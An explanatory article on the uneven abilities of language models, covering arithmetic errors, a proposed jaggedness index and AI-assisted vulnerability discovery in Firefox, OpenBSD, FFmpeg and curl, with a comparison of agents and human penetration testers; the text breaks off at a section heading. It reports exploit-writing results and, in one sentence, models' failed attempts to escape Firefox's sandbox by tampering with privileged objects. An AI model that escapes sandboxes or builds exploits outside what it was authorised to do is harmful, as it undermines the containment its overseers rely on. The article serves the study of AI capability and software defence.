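# Why language models find software vulnerabilities well but calculate and joke poorly

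## What uneven capability means and how it can be measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Its abilities are uneven, or jagged, when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the human one, so that it performs like an expert on some tasks and badly on others that people find easy. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used one called Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break a program's security. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Yet models still make mistakes in addition, which people learn at school. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested well-known models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus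 4.1, on addition, and every model that worked without running code fell well short of perfect accuracy as the numbers grew longer. Chat models can also tell jokes, but they often repeat the same few.

One popular explanation, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued for, is that models improve fastest on verifiable tasks, those whose results a program can check easily and reliably. This can explain at most part of the unevenness. It fits jokes, because only a person can judge whether a joke is funny. It doesn't fit arithmetic as well. A pocket calculator can check a sum, and a short script can produce a million sums with correct answers, so if ease of checking were the whole explanation, addition would be among the things models do best. The rest depends on how models write, how developers train them, and what a given test allows them to use.

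### How a language model writes and learns

A model writes one token at a time. A token is often a word or a piece of a word, and sometimes a group of up to three digits. The model takes in everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The words "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability, and "grapes" a very low one.

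This way of writing suits prose better than numbers. Models have notoriously answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, traces this mistake to the tokens: the model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and 11 is larger than 9. The order of writing also causes mistakes. People add from right to left, because a carry from the units can change the tens and then the hundreds, whereas a model writes the leftmost digits first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) uses the example 147 + 255. The answer begins with a 4, because the units carry a 1 into the tens, which then add up to 10 and carry a 1 into the hundreds. Without the carry from the units, the tens add up to only 9, and the answer would begin with a 3. The models in the study relied on a rule of thumb that takes into account only one digit ahead, which works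 for most sums of two numbers but fails for this one.

The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. Training sets these weights in several stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. A training program gives the model a passage with the next word missing, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that word likelier. It repeats this over web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever else the developer can gather. The model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of arithmetic, but the target is always what somebody wrote, whether or not it was correct or funny. The mix of text also affects what the model learns. Small integers, round numbers and dates are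 common in ordinary writing, as Ni points out, while long strings of digits are rare, so the model gets little practice with long strings.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of conversations and instructions. They then apply preference tuning, in which human raters choose the best of several replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they chose. Often a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and stands in for them. The checker is the person or program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. In preference tuning, it is a human rater judging by taste, or a model that imitates those judgments.

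Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the most recent of the main training stages. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a coding task or a mathematics question with a known answer. The attempts differ because the choice of tokens is partly random. A program then runs the code against tests or compares the final answer with the correct one, and training makes the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less so. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back over failed steps.

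In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy named OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first demonstration of such a model, and attributed most of 2025's progress to longer runs of this kind of training. *The State Of LLMs 2025*, by Raschka, reports that by the end of that year essentially every major developer had released a "reasoning" or "thinking" model, though pretraining remained the foundation for all of them.

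### Direct answers, written reasoning and tools

A model's score means little unless you know how the model was allowed to work. A direct answer is given at once, with no intermediate steps or outside help. With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model first writes out its working, which it can then read as it produces each new token. When adding numbers, for example, it can write down a carry and use it in the next step, as a person does on paper. With tool use, the model can run other programs while it works, such as a calculator, Python code, or a debugger, which lets a programmer watch software as it runs.

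"Without tools" covers both direct answers and written reasoning, which can give very different results. Ni tested Google's Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest thinking settings on a set of elementary number tasks. The low setting used no thinking tokens, while the high setting used about 6,000 per question and 21 times as many tokens in total. On numbers longer than the usual range, accuracy rose from 63.4% at the low setting to 85.0% at the high one. On numbers of familiar length, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, so the extra working seems to have introduced mistakes where the model already did well. Accuracy on school-style word problems rose much more, from 26.4% to 78.2%, but on a plain arithmetic test from another benchmark it barely changed, from 77.0% to 77.2%. Depending on the test chosen, the same paper could be used to argue that Gemini 3 can handle numbers or that it cannot.

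The two conditions are not perfectly separate either. On the same tasks, Gemini 3's replies averaged 169 tokens at the low setting and 38 at the high setting. Since the answers fit into 38 tokens, the "minimal" replies at the low setting probably contained some working. Bie and colleagues ended their question with "Write just the answer", but that instruction applies only to the visible reply, and a reasoning model may also have done some hidden work first.

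A model's measured ability also depends on its tools. Bie and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. With code execution, it usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition, and it was the only model tested whose accuracy held up on long numbers. It still made some errors because it either didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

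Researchers noticed before language models existed that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Seeing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has refined these skills for something like a billion years, whereas abstract thought is recent and people have not yet mastered it.

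Language models only partly fit this pattern, because some of their weaknesses were in tasks that Moravec had considered easy for machines. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-3 did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which ordinary computers had done without error for decades.

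Moravec's paradox may also owe much to which tasks researchers study. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, with a measure of how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so tasks that are harder for people will seem easier for machines, even if this isn't true of tasks in general. The same objection applies to comparing software flaws, sums and jokes, which were chosen because they contrast. These examples can show that large mismatches exist and help to explain them, but they cannot show how common they are.

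The word "jagged" entered the discussion through a study of office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On a further task, chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without. The tasks looked about equally hard to the consultants, so they could not easily tell which side of the "jagged technological frontier" they were on. In this study, the frontier separated tasks where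 GPT-4 helped people from tasks where it misled them. Later writers also use "jagged" to describe the scores a model earns alone, which are a different measurement.

In July 2024, Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail at "very dumb problems", such as deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the expression's history for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Ethan Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the earlier consulting study, which he had co-written. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before.

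Other names for the phenomenon carry slightly different claims. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "strange intelligence" to argue against ranking AI on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, use "ability inversion" for cases where a model looks strong on advanced tasks but is unreliable at basic ones. They are concerned with measurement, because a high score on a hard test does not establish that the model is reliable at the simpler skills beneath it. That inference is usually safe with people because, as Mitchell notes, someone who is good at one thing tends to be good at similar things.

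### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues proposed a way to measure how uneven a model's capabilities are. The first step is to list tasks, which could be based on psychologists' categories of mental ability, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the ways people actually use AI. There are only ten or twenty psychological categories, which is manageable, but they describe human abilities and may miss some that a model has. Practical skills mean more to users, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. Actual use changes with the economy and always lags behind what models can do.

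Next, the method restates each of the model's scores in terms of how people do on the same task. Take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average, and a z of −1 means it is one below. Morris and colleagues then clip the result at a limit C, for instance 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. Without the limit, one enormous superhuman score would outweigh the rest, and a task that no human can do could give an infinite value. The drawback is that a model slightly above the limit gets the same score as one far above it.

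The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

An index of 0 means that the model is above or below people by the same amount on every task. J measures spread, not ability, so a model that was equally bad at everything relative to people would also score 0. The comparison is with a group because individual people are uneven too. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that group counts as smooth.

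The worked example in the paper, from January 2026, uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5. That gives (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, or roughly the top 3% of the human group. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16%. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between 1.99 and −1.02.

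| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | Jaggedness index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks and less jagged, because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 on the mathematics.

Morris and colleagues say that two tasks can only illustrate the method. Adding a third task could reverse the ranking of the two models, even if neither model changed. If both scored two standard deviations below people on the new task, the index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would rise from 1.50 to 1.70, and the index for Gemini 3 Pro from 0.91 to 1.76. The newer model would then come out as slightly more jagged than the older one.

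The choice of human comparison group matters just as much. The mathematics average in the example comes from people who sat a demanding competition, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle average is for people in general. Ordinary adults would probably answer very few AIME questions correctly. If they were the comparison group, both models would likely reach the maximum of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would become 2.01 and 1.26.

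Published tests are a biased sample of tasks for building such an index. Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models, from four major conferences between 2023 and 2025, into 14 areas of ability. Understanding meaning in language accounted for 22.3% of the papers and reasoning for 21.3%, while six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. Results also depend on how narrow the tasks are. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares systems on eight broad abilities and reports that they differ in overall level but have broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. They are strong in language and general knowledge and weak in planning actions. On Ni's narrower number tasks, the models had different strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 could compare much longer decimals than its rivals, and Gemini 3 was best at counting digits. *LLM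 Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (May 2026) described the systematic study of such profiles as still at an early stage.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may belong to one period in AI development and that a sufficiently advanced system could remove its own weak spots. Their index could track such a change only for tasks with a known average and spread of human scores on the same test. Both would be fairly easy to get for addition, but jokes have no scores until somebody rates them. Anthropic's count of unknown vulnerabilities includes neither figure, because it records what one model found, not how a group of security researchers would have done on the same code.

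## Claude Mythos Preview's search for unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems

An unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is a flaw that the software's developers have not noticed. They have had zero days to fix it, so whoever finds it first can use it even against people who install every update. Many companies pay outsiders to report such flaws. These rewards, called bug bounties, range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), an announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

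Few people are good at finding unknown software flaws. *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, explains that an attacker might put many months of costly human effort into finding one. As recently as 2025, finding a single such flaw in a well-defended program would have been an emergency.

People look for unknown flaws in two main ways, code review and fuzzing. In code review, an expert reads the program's source code and looks for cases its programmers overlooked, such as a number larger than they allowed for. This can uncover very subtle mistakes, but it is slow. In fuzzing, a computer feeds the program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. A crash often means that the program has read or written memory it shouldn't have, and an attacker can sometimes use that mistake to take control of the machine. Fuzzing is cheap enough to run for years,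 but it leaves gaps because some code is harder to fuzz. Elite researchers find what fuzzers miss largely by reasoning about the source code, and Mozilla wrote that computers had been "completely incapable" of this until a few months earlier.

### How the model searched

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described Anthropic's search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and told the model to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and ran the program to test it, using a debugger when needed. It revised its ideas until it either found evidence of a flaw and wrote a report, or gave up. Many copies worked at once on different files so that they didn't all find the same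 flaw, and another copy screened out reports that were correct but trivial.

Claude Mythos Preview's search is closer to expert code review than to fuzzing, except that the model can test a suspected flaw immediately. Anthropic said the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human steering. People still chose the programs to search, built the system around the model and checked the most serious reports before sending them to developers.

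Models find flaws much more reliably when they can run the program. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, the Firefox team describes asking earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to find flaws by reading code alone. This showed some promise but produced too many false reports to be practical. That changed once the team used systems in which a model could write a test, run it and discard any suspected flaw it could not reproduce.

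Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, in which a program uses memory outside the area meant for it. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons. Operating systems and browsers are largely written in C and C++, which do not prevent such errors, and experts have already removed most of the easy ones. The researchers also knew this kind of flaw well and could verify it easily, because a tool called AddressSanitizer automatically detects memory errors as the program runs. Flaws in the rules for who may log in are harder to verify because they need not cause a crash. The headline results therefore come mostly from the kind of vulnerability that suits the method best.

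Unknown flaws also make a good test because a model cannot have memorised them. In older security tests, a model often has to rediscover a published vulnerability, so a correct answer may come from its training text. Mythos Preview had also reached the top of most of Anthropic's existing tests.

One of those tests still allows a reasonably fair comparison between models. Anthropic ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, so extra attempts cannot explain the improvement. It graded the worst crash from each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at grades 1 and 2, and a single crash at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5.

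The change was even larger in writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a vulnerability. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts on flaws it had found in Firefox, all of which Mozilla had since repaired. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, 181 attempts succeeded, though this is not a count of separate flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute the new abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for them.

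### The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security and used on some firewalls and high-security servers. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD's networking code that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

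The second example is in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to read and write video files. Researchers have fuzzed it heavily and even written papers on how to do so. Mythos Preview found a memory error in its code for a common video format. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Ordinary videos never come near the extreme case that triggers it, which helps explain why years of automated testing missed it. The flaw isn't especially dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought a working attack would be hard to build. Mythos Preview also found other vulnerabilities in FFmpeg over several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000 in total. The project had repaired three of them by the time of the post.

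The model found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' programs and data separate when they share a computer in a data centre, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

These examples come from a much larger set of reports that few people had examined. Anthropic hired security professionals to check the most serious ones. In the 198 reports they had reviewed, they gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if the remaining reports hold up equally well, they contain over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. That is a large assumption, because the reviewed reports were selected for their severity and may not resemble the rest. The 89% also measures only how often Anthropic's contractors agreed with the model about severity,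 not how often each program's developers accept a report.

When the post appeared, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could safely describe only a few. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed since April and that Anthropic already had the finding then. The hash doesn't show how serious the finding is.

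Few outsiders could repeat the search. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) noted that Anthropic had given only roughly 50 organisations access to the model, including Microsoft and Apple, and called the evidence that came with the announcement "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Mozilla, however, used the model on its own code and had to fix any reported flaws that turned out to be real.

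### What Mozilla fixed in Firefox

Mozilla's work with Anthropic began with an older model, Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. It fixed all 22 in Firefox 148.

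Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed every one as a real bug, which Carlini and colleagues cite as a perfect result. Only about one in five concerned a security flaw, and the other 90 or so were mostly ordinary bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). A crash detector can show that a bug exists, but deciding whether it threatens anyone's security takes further judgement.

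Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found during its first evaluation of an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In 2025 it had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month from all sources, a rate at which 271 would have taken at least nine months. The vulnerabilities included a 15-year-old flaw in how Firefox handles the captions of web forms and a 20-year-old flaw in a component that converts documents from one format to another.

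Mozilla attributes the increase from 22 to 271 both to more capable models and to its own improved techniques for directing them. After receiving Anthropic's first reports in February, the Firefox team built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The system assigned files to many copies of the model, removed duplicate reports and passed the rest to engineers. Before it had Mythos Preview, the team tried the system with Opus 4.6 and found what it called "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla found that each new model improved the whole process, but it did not publish counts for the two models on the same code with the same system, so we can't tell how much of the twelvefold rise is due to Mythos Preview.

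Fixing the bugs still took a lot of human work, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. These included the 271, another 41 reported by outsiders, and 111 from Mozilla's own work. The 111 were split roughly equally among Mythos Preview bugs fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing.

A bug can get a high severity rating even if an attacker couldn't use it to take over the browser. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs with certain kinds of memory error because it assumes that somebody with enough skill could exploit them, and it doesn't normally build an exploit to check. This policy is sensible for a defender, but it means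 that the "180 high-severity vulnerabilities" are flaws worth repairing urgently, and the number of practical attacks would be smaller.

The search logs also record that the models tried many times to escape the sandbox by tampering with shared objects in Firefox's more privileged code, and failed. Human researchers had escaped this way several times in earlier years, and Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of repairing each case separately.

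### Later totals and newer models

Firefox releases still contained many security fixes in the autumn of 2026. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 167 vulnerabilities fixed in the version of 27 October, 108 of them high severity and none critical. That total is not directly comparable with the published lists from earlier releases, because Mozilla has changed how it counts. Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found itself under a single CVE number, the identifier used in public advisories. In Firefox 150, three CVE numbers covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, and they caution that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. They also say that Mozilla continues to use leading language models to find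 and fix security bugs, but they don't say what share the models account for.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to release similarly capable models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By August, OpenAI had reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that GPT-5.6-Cyber had helped it find two unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code.

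In November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber. The model had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). It also led to higher severity ratings for 30 known bugs, according to a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

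| Reported in 2026 | What the count covers | Vulnerabilities | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Found with Claude Opus 4.6, fixed in Firefox 148 | 22 | 14 |
| April | Found with Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 180 |
| October | Everything fixed in Firefox 159, however found | 167 | 108 |
| November | High-severity flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | 81 |

The count of 81 is not enough to tell whether GPT-6 Cyber is better or worse than Mythos Preview, because GPT-6 Cyber searched Firefox after Mozilla had removed hundreds of flaws and the browser had gained new code. It does show that Firefox still had high-severity flaws after the spring's repairs.

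OpenAI's larger figure, 948 Linux exploits, measures skill at exploiting vulnerabilities rather than discovering new ones. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same research system.

### Finding what experts missed and outperforming an expert

Mozilla, which has years of experience with the work of the world's best security researchers, considers Mythos Preview "every bit as capable". It found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't. It also saw no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Because people design software like Firefox in parts that other people can understand, Mozilla does not expect future models to uncover wholly new forms of vulnerability. Its account suggests that the model's advantage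 comes more from how much code it can examine, and how cheaply, than from deeper insight into the code.

This opinion deserves weight because it comes from engineers who had to deal with every report, but it isn't based on a direct comparison with human experts. The age of a flaw doesn't provide that comparison either. Nobody reported the OpenBSD mistake for 27 years, but most experts probably never examined those lines. FFmpeg is a somewhat stronger case because researchers had tested it intensively, although much of that testing was fuzzing, which is weak at finding exactly this kind of flaw.

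The average penetration tester in the United States, whom organisations pay to try to break into their systems, earns about $125,000 a year. The $20,000 spent on OpenBSD would therefore buy around two months of a tester's time, before overheads. A specialist in operating systems would cost more, and might have found the same flaw in those two months, different ones, or nothing. Without a specialist's attempt on the same code for comparison, we can tell from the price that a search by the model is affordable, but not that the model would do better than a person.

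Unlike the Mythos search, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested systems partly on known flaws. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in copies of real open-source programs, totalling 54 million lines of code, and seven teams' automated systems tried to find and repair them. Together, the systems found 54 of them (86%), up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152.

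Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could count the nine that no system found. Nobody can do this for Firefox, where the number of remaining flaws is unknown. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, so the challenge compared the entrants only with one another and not with experts. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than those that programmers make by accident.

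### The ARTEMIS comparison with ten professionals

In December 2025, four months before Mythos Preview, Lin, Jones and colleagues published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professionals and several AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and decide on their next step, search for weaknesses in the same university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others that investigate several machines at once, and a separate part checks their findings before submission.

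Lin and colleagues scored each participant by adding up two numbers for every valid finding i, its technical complexity TC and a weight W for its seriousness:

S = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

W was 8 for a critical vulnerability, 5 for a high-severity one, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. If the participant had exploited the vulnerability, TC was the difficulty of detecting it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant had only confirmed its existence, TC was the difficulty of detecting it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it. The formula rewards hard and serious findings over a long list of easy ones.

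The study tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used only GPT-5, and the other used several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the top four of the 15 scored entrants and three lower-placed agents.

| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
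| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version with mixed models beat nine of the ten professionals, and its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would still have come second on seriousness alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. But it was less accurate than most of the professionals. Two of its 11 findings were invalid, as were five of the GPT-5 version's 11, compared with only two of the 71 findings the professionals submitted in total.

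GPT-5 appears three times in the table, in seventh, eleventh and last place. Only the software around the model differed, so an agent's poor result can be due more to that software than to the model. Three other agents scored nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled at an early stage.

The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, barely less than the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but came seventh.

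The agents and the professionals made different mistakes. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it worked poorly with graphical interfaces. It also reported that it had logged in to a system with a standard password when the system had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that anyone looking at the screen would have avoided. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server, which none of the professionals did. The professionals gave up when their browsers refused to load the server's outdated page, but ARTEMIS used text commands and didn't have this problem.

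Lin and colleagues then chose four vulnerabilities that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed, and gave its GPT-5 version hints of varying strength. With enough help, it found all four. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising where a vulnerability might be, rather than doing the technical work that followed.

The study has limits as a contest. Ten people are too few for a reliable statistical comparison, and real penetration tests usually last longer, one or two weeks. The network's staff knew about the test and let through suspicious activity they would normally have blocked. The winner had also studied the network's public side before the test began. A team would have done far better than any individual, because the ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two of them had noticed.

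The ARTEMIS result is hard to apply to Mythos Preview mainly because the work was different. Breaking into a network often means finding weak passwords, careless settings and outdated programs, while Anthropic and Mozilla were looking for unreported mistakes in source code. ARTEMIS gives good evidence that agents built on 2025 models could outperform most of a small group of professionals at breaking into a network. For finding unreported mistakes, the evidence is a long list of flaws that people had missed and the opinion of experienced engineers. A fair contest would combine planted flaws, as in DARPA's challenge, with human experts, as in the ARTEMIS study, and have the experts search the same code on the same budget as the model.

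## How many AI-reported vulnerabilities hold up: curl and the 2026 counts

A program's maintainers have to read every vulnerability report, decide whether it is correct, and fix any real flaws. A tool that sends them many mistaken reports can take up more of their time than it saves. The number of reports therefore matters no more than the confirmation rate, which is the share of reported vulnerabilities that maintainers accept as real. Some of the most detailed public figures come from curl, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the reports the project receives.

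curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with a library that other developers can build into their own software. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. New flaws in it are hard to find. Its developers have written and rewritten each line about four times on average, they have fuzzed the program for years, and outside firms have audited it. By spring 2026 they had also searched it with several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security and one from a company called AISLE. Within eight to ten months, those tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes and found probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

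### The Mythos scan of May 2026

On 6 May, curl received a report on a scan of its 178,000 lines of code with Claude Mythos Preview. Stenberg had been promised access to the model but never received it, so someone who already had access ran the scan. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false positives that described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost none of these were false alarms.

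Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing", having seen no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools did. But Stenberg also wrote that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that a project new to them would probably find a huge number.

The scan is weak evidence even on that narrower point. Earlier tools had already found the easier bugs, as Stenberg acknowledged. According to the report's note on methods, the scan checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source code, whereas in Anthropic's own search the model ran the program to test suspected flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, also points out that curl offers attackers much less to work on than a browser or an operating system does, and that the results from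 Firefox went the other way. The essay cites a test by the security company XBOW, which judged Mythos Preview "substantially better than prior models at finding vulnerability candidates", though each candidate must still be confirmed.

The short list in May did not mean that curl had few flaws left. In April, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, had said that the company found five published curl vulnerabilities (Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). By the autumn AISLE's total was 35, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from those months. Unless curl's developers introduced most of those flaws over the summer, the May scan had missed them. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May.

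In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used a new service called OSS Scanner to find one of the worst flaws, which curl rated as high severity. It was a memory error in which curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. The May scan had found no memory errors. Stenberg thought an attack would most likely crash the program, because taking control of a machine this way required many unlikely conditions. Even so, the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

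### Forty-five reports from OSS Scanner

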